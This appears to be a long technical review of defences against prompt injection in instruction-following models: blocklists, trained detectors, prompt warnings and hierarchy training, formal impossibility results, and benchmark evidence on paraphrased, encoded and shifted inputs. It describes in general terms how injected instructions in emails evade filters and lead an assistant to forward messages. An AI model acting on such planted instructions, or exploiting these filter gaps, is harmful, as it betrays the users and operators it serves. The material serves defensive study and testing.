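# Robustness of instruction-following defences to model updates and unforeseen phrasings

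## How defences on instruction-following models work and what an update changes

Instruction-following is a language model's tendency to do what its operator or user tells it, within the limits that they and its developer have set. Many software products depend on it. The operator, the company or person who builds the product, writes standing instructions in ordinary language (the system prompt), and the model applies them to what users type and to any emails, documents or web pages the product fetches. The fetched text can also contain instructions, and text planted there to give the model new ones is called a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

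Operators defend against prompt injection with lists of forbidden phrases, trained classifiers that score incoming text, and warnings in the prompt itself. They usually tune these defences on one version of one model and on the attack wordings known at the time. But providers release new versions every few months, and an attacker can express the same instruction in another surface form (other words, another language or another encoding). The robustness of a defence is the share of its measured protection that remains after such changes.

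An operator might run an email assistant whose system prompt tells the model to summarise incoming messages and never forward them. The model can still call the mailbox's send function, because users also dictate replies to it. The operator has added two defences. A blocklist refuses any incoming message that contains one of a few dozen phrases typical of injection attempts, and a warning in the prompt tells the model to treat emails as material to summarise and ignore any instructions inside them. The operator wrote the warning while the product ran on version A of the model and reworded it until that version ignored the instructions in every one of the operator's test messages, but nobody has tried the warning on version B.

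### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Chat software shows the user separate messages, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" to the model. A template joins the messages in order and inserts control tokens, which mark where each message begins and whose it is.

In the email assistant, the application takes the operator's instructions and adds the user's request, such as one for a summary of the morning's mail. The model responds with a call to the mail tool. The application then fetches the emails and appends their text under a marker that names the tool. The template renders all of this as one string, which the model continues. The ban on forwarding and a stranger's email are both parts of that string, separated by a few markers.

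The markers also determine which message takes priority when instructions conflict. In the harmony format, which OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the order of authority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Such a ranking is called an instruction hierarchy. Harmony's "system" message holds the provider's own settings, such as the model's identity and the current date, while the text that most people call the system prompt goes into the "developer" message. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, gives tool output even less authority than harmony does. According to a passage quoted in the developer-forum thread *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?*, tool messages and quoted or untrusted text have no authority, so under those rules no email could instruct the assistant.

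However, the rules describe what the provider intends, and nothing in the computation enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it processes both instructions and data by predicting the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) likewise attributes successful injection to models that still do not fully follow the hierarchy.

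Some evidence suggests that models infer the role of a text more from its style than from its role marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this using probes, small classifiers trained to identify from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The probes were trained on identical text wrapped in different role markers, so that they could learn only the effect of the markers. When the style of a text suggested one role and its marker indicated another, the probes mostly indicated the role suggested by the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. An email that reads like a request from the user can therefore gain some of the user's authority, whatever its marker.

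### Four places for a defence

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides the input into a trusted prompt, which the system's designer wrote, and untrusted data such as retrieved documents, tool results and web pages. Defences act at four points between that data and the model's response.

The application first checks the incoming email against a blocklist of words or text patterns and refuses it on a match, before any model processes it. Developers tune the list on attacks they have collected or imagined. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, credits such lists with speed and high precision on known attack vocabulary, but faults them for missing paraphrases and attacks in languages other than English. David C advises wariness of the whole approach because attacks can be rephrased in endless ways. A model update doesn't change the list, but it can make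 the list less useful if the new version acts on more unlisted wordings.

The next stage, in products that have one, is a detector, a classifier that scores the email as an attack or as harmless. Its developers start from a small language model (Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters) and train it further on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the application refuses the input. Both the labelled texts and the threshold reflect the inputs available at the time. Detectors handle paraphrase better than blocklists do, according to Munirathinam, but they wrongly flag many legitimate questions about prompt injection. Such questions are hard-benign inputs, which are harmless but resemble attacks. For the email assistant, a newsletter on computer security would be one. Some products also compare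 each new input with a store of past attacks by similarity of meaning, which fails on an attack unlike anything in the store.

The prompt-level defence is a warning, a reminder or a layout inside the sequence that sets the untrusted text apart. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests using XML tags, paired labels like those in web-page code, to show where a supporting document begins and ends, and David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking data sections makes injection harder. The operator tunes this defence on the main model by trying a wording, seeing what the model does and revising. The operator cannot tell from this whether a wording works because it states the rule clearly or because it happens to suit version A. OpenAI notes that the best content and order for a prompt may vary with the model. The operator also cannot count on the warning staying secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak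 System-Prompt Secrets* cites a survey of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their makers' own instructions, which found 92.2% of them vulnerable to extraction of the system prompt.

The provider trains the last defence into the model's weights. In instruction hierarchy training, the provider gives the model conversations in which instructions of different rank conflict, and reinforces responses that follow the higher-ranked instruction. Operators cannot inspect these training conversations. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model trained like this might resist a malicious email. With role perception, it recognises the text as tool output and ignores any commands in it, however they are phrased. With attack memorisation, it matches the text to a pattern from its training and refuses. Only role perception would carry over to new wordings. Ye and colleagues judge that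 current defences rely on memorisation, partly because human testers succeed nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Their own attack tests used six OpenAI models from 2025, and later models may differ.

David C would prioritise ordinary software that limits what the system can do over any of these four defences. He also endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the email assistant would lose the send function whenever it handled a stranger's message, so the message's phrasing would matter much less. If a product keeps the function, its safety depends on the four defences.

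### Measuring a defence

A worked case shows how the usual figures relate. Munirathinam, an independent researcher who maintains an open-source detection library, tested a combination of its detectors on 50 template-generated business documents, 30 of which contained a paraphrased injection. The reported recall of 0.733 and F1 of 0.815 fix the counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
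| Documents with an injection | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Harmless documents | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 22 of 30, or 73%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 2 of 20, or 10%. With only 20 harmless documents that second figure is very loose: a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, 22 of 24. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

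F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.815

F1 depends heavily on the proportion of inputs that are attacks. If one email in a thousand carries an injection, and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the detector raises about 100 false alarms per thousand emails and catches, on average, fewer than one attack. F1 then drops from 0.815 to about 0.014. For a mailbox, recall and the false-positive rate are therefore more useful than F1, and each should be reported with the number of cases behind it.

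All of these figures depend on a fixed threshold. AUC does not, because it is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Munirathinam quotes an AUC of 0.9971 for another group's detector and objects that its training and test data came from matched distributions. AUC can also be misleading for a deployed detector. If unfamiliar inputs lower all scores together, attacks can still rank above harmless inputs while most of them fall below the threshold that the operator set on older data.

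Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that lead the model to do something its instructions forbid, which for the email assistant means forwarding a message. It depends on both the detector and the model. If the detector misses 8 of 30 attacks, as above, and version A of the model acts on 2 of those 8, the attack success rate is 2 in 30, or about 7%. If version B acts on 6 of the same 8, the rate triples to 20%, but recall stays at 73%, so an operator who watches only the detector's figures would not see the change.

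### What an update can alter

The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's responses. OpenAI warns in *Prompt engineering* that even snapshots within one model family could produce different results, and OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells developers to measure constantly for that reason. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* lists better instruction-following among the benefits of a new version, but this could either strengthen or weaken the defences of an assistant that processes strangers' mail. Version B might follow the ban on forwarding more reliably, or it might act more readily on instructions in the emails.

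Safety training usually changes along with the weights. The provider may have trained the model on new kinds of conflict in the instruction hierarchy, or changed which requests it refuses. A warning that was necessary on version A may then be redundant on version B, or may make version B refuse to summarise harmless messages.

Changes to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, are harder to notice. A new tokenizer can split an unusual spelling or a less common script differently, so the model receives different input from identical text. Templates change too. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two fine-tunes of the same base model that mark the user's turn with different control tokens. Using the wrong tokens makes either model drastically worse. An operator who runs an open-weight model has to use the right template, while the provider of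 a hosted model handles this out of the operator's sight.

The provider may also place text above the operator's instructions. In the harmony format, the system message sets the model's identity, the date, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools, and it outranks everything the operator writes. When a provider edits such a message on a hosted service, it changes the context in which the model interprets the operator's warning.

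Finally, the serving software can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can, and these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The classifiers matter because an attack success rate measured through a hosted service includes the effect of any filter the provider runs. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that an October 2026 API version rejects requests that set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. An operator who tuned a warning at the lowest temperature therefore cannot repeat those tests on that version.

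### Snapshots, aliases and forced retirement

A snapshot is a fixed, dated model version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version. Google Cloud describes its auto-updated aliases as always pointing to the latest stable model. According to a copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google pointed the alias `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, the day it released that model. An application that called the alias moved to the new model with no change to its own code.

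A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. At Anthropic, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme with the 4.6 generation. In *The next generation of Claude Models*, Anthropic wrote that the older aliases typically switched to a new snapshot within a week, and recommended dated versions for production. OpenAI also recommends pinning a snapshot.

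Pinning works until the provider withdraws the snapshot. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on June 5, 2026 and retired it on August 5, exactly a year after the date in the snapshot's name. OpenAI states a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and compliance. But it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from notice on October 14, 2026 to shutdown on January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement for both, so an operator who stayed on a stable snapshot as long as possible will move forward several model generations at once.

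OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers of its self-serve platform can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs. A detector or hardened assistant built by fine-tuning will therefore stop working when its base model is shut down, and its owner will have to rebuild it by other means.

Apple tells developers to record what their prompts produce on the old model before they move to the new one, because the old model is available for comparison only during the beta programme. Similarly, once the provider retires version A, its responses to the test messages survive only if the email assistant's operator saved them. The operator can then no longer run version A as a baseline for judging how the warning performs on version B.

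## Theory: why a list of forbidden phrasings cannot be complete

The email assistant's blocklist holds a few dozen phrases, and its operator can add more after every incident. The list would be complete if it matched every email that contains an instruction for the model to forward messages. To be useful, it would also have to let ordinary mail through.

### Counting the wordings

If an instruction has ten words and its writer can choose each from five interchangeable words, it has 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible wordings in one language with standard spelling. If the writer can also spell each word in two ways, there are ten options for each word and the total rises to 10^10, or ten billion. Each additional language or encoding adds millions more.

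Real sentences are at least this flexible. For *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012), annotators built networks of English sentences that all translate the same Arabic or Chinese sentence. The 204 source sentences averaged 24 words. Working two to two and a half hours per sentence, a single annotator produced a median of 100,000 to 7.8 billion wordings, depending on the source language and the working method. Merging all annotators' networks raised the median to as much as 850 billion.

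Even these networks, with their billions of sentences, did not contain every translation that other people had written independently. Turning such a translation into its nearest match in the network took edits amounting to 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were small, involving an optional "the" or "of", an obvious equivalent that nobody had entered, or a variant spelling.

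These totals overstate the operator's task, however, because a blocklist entry is usually a word or short phrase, and one entry matches every sentence that contains it. In the ten-position example, a list of single words cuts the total quickly:

| Words banned at each position | Entries in the list | Wordings that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,765,625 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 20 | 59,049 |
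| 3 | 30 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 |

Banning all five words at a single position would stop all 9.8 million wordings with five entries, but it would also stop a great deal of ordinary mail, because people write "forward" and "message" to each other every day. To avoid these false alarms, the operator has to ban longer phrases, which takes 5^3 = 125 entries for a phrase covering three positions and 5^5 = 3,125 for one covering five. The operator also has to know every word that fits. If they ban five words at one position but miss a sixth, the 5^9 wordings that use it, almost two million, get through.

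An attacker needs only one paraphrase that makes the model act, though not every paraphrase will. If one in a thousand of the wordings in the table's second row worked, an attacker would still have about 1,000 usable attacks, and a model update could change which wordings those are.

### A filter weaker than the model

A filter is complete only if it recognises every text that the main model can read as an instruction. Any such text that it does not recognise gets through. A blocklist recognises strings of characters, while the model behind it can follow instructions that are paraphrased, written in many languages or encoded in a number of ways.

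A detector narrows this gap without closing it, because it is usually a much smaller model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, note that even Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, is significantly smaller than models like GPT-5 or Gemini. Operators use smaller filters partly because the filter runs on every input, which adds cost and delay. More fundamentally, an operator with a filter as capable as the model could use it in place of the model, and would then need some way to control the filter's own behaviour. A filter that can follow everything the main model can follow may also act on an instruction hidden in the text it is checking.

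An update that makes the model more capable can increase the number of phrasings that the model understands but the blocklist misses. Suppose version A of the email assistant's model cannot understand a rare script and version B can. A blocklist with no entries in that script was adequate for version A but does not protect version B from instructions written in it.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

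*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. A syntactic rule defines the permitted set by patterns that a program can look for, as a blocklist does. A semantic rule defines it by what the text means or does, and the paper's main theorems concern semantic rules.

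One of these results applies Rice's theorem (1953) that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A text sent to a language model can contain a program, or instructions that amount to one, so no filter can decide in every case whether the behaviour that a text describes is permitted. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. It does not strictly apply to deployed systems, whose inputs and memory are finite, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They cite decades of work on virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard for such systems.

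Their other main result holds for texts of limited length, but it concerns the model's output. It has three premises:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as encryption, to its answer.
- The user may be able to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after a transformation that its recipient can undo.

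Suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Any permitted output could be a forbidden text in transformed form, so the filter would have to forbid it too, which is a contradiction. The filter can therefore be consistent only if it permits everything or nothing.

Glukhov and colleagues note that this proof does not extend to input filtering, which is what a blocklist for incoming mail does. In the later conference version, *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, so requiring a filter that can verify every text may be too conservative.

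The output theorem also applies only partly to the email assistant. A mail tool must be able to read a command to carry it out, so an ordinary program can detect when the model tries to send something. But the program cannot rule out that an apparently innocent reply carries hidden information to a recipient who knows how to extract it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some model and some source of attack prompts, no input filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the attacks from harmless prompts. This is because the model has time for a computation that the filter cannot finish. The proof assumes that the filter's developers could query the model but the running filter has no access to the model's weights. It also assumes that harmless prompts are highly varied and that the filter must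 accept nearly all of them. Finally, it assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a preset amount of computation.

A companion theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm may emerge only over the long term and that neither the model nor the filter can measure it directly. Ball and colleagues observe that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Forwarding a private message to a stranger, for example, is usually easy to recognise as harmful.

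Both theorems state that a suitable model exists, not that every model behaves like it. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their input theorem may seem contrived, but they cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars through a weakness that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. This attack is a reason to take strange constructions seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed against ordinary models.

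The 2026 version's stronger conclusion, that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability, doesn't follow for an ordinary deployment. A small detector might stop 95% of the attacks that a particular product receives without contradicting the theorem. The theorem rules out an external filter that needs few resources and has a guarantee that holds for every model. Without that guarantee, operators who change models every few months have to retest the filter with each new one.

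### From old inputs to new ones

An operator may care more about a good test score than about worst cases. Learning theory describes how much of such a score carries over to different inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on one source of data and used on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user, whose mail is different.

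Write h for the detector, and call its share of wrong decisions its error. The central result is then:

error of h on new inputs ≤ error of h on old inputs + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the old and new inputs, where both classifiers come from the same family as h. Half of d is the largest such difference for any pair in the family, so d/2 lies between 0 and 1. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new inputs that any single classifier in the family achieves.

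To prove the bound, let h* be that best joint classifier. On the new inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new inputs exceeds their rate on the old ones by at most ½ d. On the old inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A high test score makes only the first term small. For an injection filter, the effect is clearest when only attacks are counted, so that error is the share of attacks missed. λ is then zero if the family contains a classifier that flags everything, since that classifier misses no attacks. Suppose a detector has 98% recall on the old attacks, and ½ d between old and new phrasings is 0.6. The bound then allows it to miss up to 62% of the new attacks, so it guarantees only 38% recall. Actual recall may be much better, but the operator cannot tell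 from the 98%. A low overall error on new mail would be even less informative, because attacks are so rare there that a detector that flags nothing would also have a low error.

A model update can raise the joint error term λ even when the incoming texts stay the same. Suppose the operator counts an email as an attack only if the model would act on it. Version B acts on emails that version A ignored, which make up 10% of the test set, and the two versions agree on the rest. On each email in that 10%, any fixed classifier is right for one version and wrong for the other, so λ is at least 0.10, although the divergence between the two sets of texts is zero. A detector that was perfect for version A would miss all of those emails after the update.

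Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a closely related divergence without knowing which inputs are attacks. The operator labels each input as old or new and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in the family does no better than chance, the estimate is 0. If it mislabels only 10% of each group, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. An operator could compare a detector's test set with a month of real mail in this way, and a high value would be a warning that the test score may not transfer.

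The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the family. For a detector with tens of millions of parameters, this term is too large for the bound to give a useful number from any realistic sample, so the bound is more useful for explaining where errors come from than for calculating them. The method also needs a sample of the new inputs, which nobody has for phrasings that attackers have not yet tried. Test designers can at least avoid averaging all results into one score. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, reports results on familiar inputs separately from those on obfuscated attacks, hard-benign inputs and shifted data.

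### The case for keeping a list

An incomplete blocklist is still useful. It takes almost no compute, so an operator can apply it to every input, even where running a detector would take too much. The same text always gives the same result, there is no threshold to choose, and instructions in an email cannot change how the matching works. An auditor can read the whole list and trace each refusal to an entry. After an incident, the operator can add the attack's wording to the list within minutes and test the new entry on stored mail to see how many harmless messages it would have blocked. A detector would need new examples and another round of training.

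These advantages remain because the theorems concern completeness and have little bearing on average performance. A list of published wordings stops attackers who copy them, and the remaining attackers have to devise their own. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attempts, and recommends logging and responding to failed tool calls because these may reveal an attack early. Blocklist matches can do the same if someone checks the log.

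The list is therefore defensible as a low-effort first layer, but not as a security boundary. David C warns buyers against any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

### Normalisation and allowlists

Text normalisation lets each entry in a list match more inputs by converting every input to a standard form before the comparison. A typical program changes capitals to lower case, collapses repeated spaces, removes invisible characters and replaces variant forms of a letter, such as the full-width letters in East Asian text, with the ordinary one. It may also decode common encodings. If ten words in a sentence can each appear in three such forms, the sentence has 3^10 = 59,049 surface forms, and normalisation reduces them all to one that a single entry can match.

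Normalisation still leaves the 9.8 million wordings from the first example, because it does not handle synonyms or translate. It also undoes only the changes that its programmer anticipated. The standard Unicode procedures, for instance, do not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets. A more aggressive program would catch more, but it would damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate letters and many names need their accents. The operator must also decide which version the model receives. If the filter checks the normalised text and the model reads the original, the model may respond to content that the filter never examined.

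Ball and colleagues extend their theorem to filters that rewrite prompts. The extension relies on watermarking schemes, which hide a mark in generated text. Some are designed so that the mark survives a certain class of edits. If such a scheme exists for a class of edits, then there is a model with attack prompts that get past any efficient filter limited to those edits. No known scheme survives every edit, so the result does not cover a filter that can rewrite a text completely. However, such a filter could also change the meaning of a harmless email.

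Unlike a list of forbidden phrasings, an allowlist accepts only inputs the operator has approved. It suits inputs with few legitimate values, such as an order number, a date or a choice from a menu. An attacker cannot fit any sentence into a field that accepts only eight digits. The input theorem of Ball and colleagues also does not apply to allowlists, because it requires a large variety of harmless prompts. When the operator can list every permitted input, the filter only has to check whether an input is on the list, and the operator can retest the model on each one after an update.

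Allowing only approved phrasings makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which only approved templates may enter or leave, and compare the resulting model to a large lookup table. Its provider could in principle check every combination of permitted inputs and outputs, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large. With only 20 approved requests, there are 20^5 = 3.2 million sequences of five.

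The email assistant cannot use an allowlist for the text of incoming mail, because it must summarise messages nobody has seen before. An allowlist of senders would help somewhat, but a trusted colleague may quote or forward a stranger's text. The operator can still restrict the send function to a list of addresses the user has approved. The model might still follow a malicious instruction, and an attacker with access to an approved account could receive the result, but the operator can check a list of addresses in a way that nobody can check a list of phrasings.

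## Tests of blocklists and detectors on unfamiliar inputs

According to the theory, no list of phrasings can be complete, but how many attacks a given list or detector misses in practice has to be measured. Three studies from 2026 did this on fixed collections of text. Many of the defences they tested scored almost perfectly on familiar inputs but much worse on unfamiliar ones, where they missed attacks and blocked harmless text.

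### A keyword list on attacks and harmless questions

Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim built *PIDS-Bench* from 35,000 English prompts, just over half of them attacks. They split the prompts into three parts, for training detectors, choosing thresholds and testing. Every reworded copy of a prompt went into the same part as its original, so a detector cannot score well just because it saw a near-copy of a test prompt in training. They then froze the files and published checksums, which let anyone repeating a test confirm that the inputs are the same. They also added separate stress sets of inputs that are rare in ordinary test data, including 1,472 hard-benign ones.

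For comparison, they wrote a list of keywords and text patterns covering four signs of an attack: phrases that override instructions, requests for the system prompt, role-play, and traces of encoding. They finished the list before testing and did not adjust it afterwards. On the ordinary test set, the list never flagged a harmless prompt, so its precision was 1.0, but it caught only 3.5% of the 2,070 attacks. It also flagged 337 of the hard-benign inputs, or 22.9%.

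The list was more than six times as likely to flag a harmless security question as to flag an attack. Its precision was perfect only because few harmless prompts in the test set used the vocabulary of attacks. At a security company, most of the emails such a list blocked could be legitimate.

### Over-blocking by trained detectors

Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves: a simple statistical model that weighs single words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They trained each one five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The other four came from other developers. ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa-PI are built to detect injections, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 classify a wider range of unsafe prompts.

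| Detector | F1, ordinary test set | Hard-benign inputs flagged, all 1,472 | Hard-benign inputs flagged, 872 from public collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair model | 0.966 | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 31.4% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 18.0% | 23.7% |

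The F1 scores favour the top three detectors because their training data came from the same collections as the ordinary test set. A high F1 score also doesn't guarantee few false positives on harder inputs. DeBERTa-v3 wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of the hard-benign inputs from public collections of chatbot prompts. Shire and Kim had selected those inputs by topic, without considering how any detector classified them.

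Wrong labels cannot explain this over-blocking. A second annotator relabelled 200 of the hard-benign inputs without seeing the original labels, and disagreed with the first annotator about whether an input was harmless in only one case.

The 31.4% comes from a deliberately difficult collection, and DeBERTa-v3 would block a smaller share of harmless emails in a normal inbox. If one harmless email in twenty were this difficult and the rest were ordinary, it would block about 2.7% of all harmless mail.

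Raising a detector's threshold lets more harmless inputs through, but also more attacks. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, and none of the detectors they had trained could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the hard-benign inputs from public collections. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average flagging rates for these inputs were 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-pair model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

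In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 scored 32.1% of all hard-benign inputs at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. Most of its mistakes were confident, so a small change in threshold would have corrected few of them. ProtectAI's detector stayed under 10% on the inputs from public collections, but it missed 14% of the ordinary attacks.

The threshold that maximised F1 on the tuning data also varied across the five training runs of DeBERTa-v3, from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who retrains a detector therefore has to choose its threshold again, even if the training data and settings stay the same.

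### Why detectors flag harmless text

The word-pair model is simple enough to inspect. Its strongest signs of an attack included the words "tool", "internal", "system", "guidelines" and "instructions", which are also common in technical writing. The model gave a score of 0.850 to a user's request for help with a system prompt that would resist hijacking.

This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't necessarily connected to what the label means. A classifier can lower its training error by using any feature that separates the examples, such as the word "instructions" if it appears in most of the attacks and few of the harmless texts.

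Shire and Kim could not inspect the two language models in the same way, but the models' errors fit the same explanation. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public hard-benign inputs phrased as instructions, such as a request to play a character or run a script, and 24.7% of the others.

To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless texts that look like attacks to the training data. These were written to the same kind of brief as the 600 hard-benign inputs that did not come from public collections. DeBERTa-v3 then flagged 0.1% of those 600, down from 48.1%. On the inputs from public collections, its rate went from 31.4% to 31.0%, which is within the variation between runs. DistilBERT's rate on the public inputs fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but five runs were too few to establish that the fall was real. Adding only 100 to 300 texts gave much the same results.

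If Shire and Kim had tested only on harmless inputs they had written themselves, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. The email assistant's operator could make that mistake by writing a few dozen harmless security questions, training on half of them and testing on the rest. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless texts from the public collections, so adding texts that more closely match the real inputs may still help.

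### New subjects and new formats

Shire and Kim tested how a change of subject affects detection, using 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each of four fields: medicine, law, finance and programming. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the attacks in every field except programming, where it caught only 43.5%. In law, it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts, with wide variation between training runs. Its overall F1 across the four fields was 0.889, which doesn't reveal the missed attacks in programming or the false positives in law.

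The word-pair model had the lower F1 on the ordinary test set but caught 91.6% of the attacks in programming. A software company that chose between the two models by that F1 would have picked the worse one for its own mail.

Changes of format mostly increased over-blocking. Shire and Kim put prompts inside JSON, a data format in which tools often return results, surrounded them with unrelated text, or added a heading like that of a system prompt. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9%, 79.6% and 91.8% of the harmless prompts in these three formats, respectively. These prompts all came from the hard-benign set, so the detector would have flagged many of them anyway, but the formats roughly doubled the rate. The result for the system-prompt heading is the least certain, because the heading may have changed what some prompts meant and nobody independent checked. An operator who changes how an application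 packages emails for its detector could see more false alarms even if the emails themselves stay the same.

Another stress set contains 405 attacks with character-level disguises, such as look-alike letters. DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT each caught about 99% of them. However, the training data contains the same types of disguise, so the result is no evidence of how well the detectors handle new ones.

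### Leaving out a whole dataset

The ordinary test set of *PIDS-Bench* draws on the same collections as its training data, so part of each trained detector's high score may come from familiarity with those collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how large this effect can be by pooling 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include injections, plain requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. The detectors were probes on the internal activity of a larger model as it processed each text.

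The usual method, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles the pool and divides it into five parts. The tester trains a classifier on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test part once. Each test part contains texts from the same datasets as the training parts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester removes one whole dataset, trains on all the others, and tests on the one removed:

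LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on the remaining datasets, and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUC. The tester repeats this for every dataset, so each one serves in turn as a held-out family, which is a whole source, language or type of phrasing that testers keep out of training and tuning so they can test on it. Fomin first merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds, and then calculated one AUC from the scores of all rounds together.

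| Model whose activity the probe uses | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the published figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama, the AUC falls from 0.996 to 0.912, which means that a randomly chosen attack scores below a randomly chosen harmless text 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

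One of the datasets consists of business emails from Enron. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. The two percentages come from different samples of the dataset, but a difference this large would matter to anyone who installed a ready-made detector in a mailbox its developers had never seen.

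The results also depended on the model the probe was attached to. When a whole dataset of attacks hidden in tool results was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both had near-perfect scores in cross-validation. A team that rebuilt its probe for a new model could therefore miss an entire class of attacks without being able to tell from the cross-validation score.

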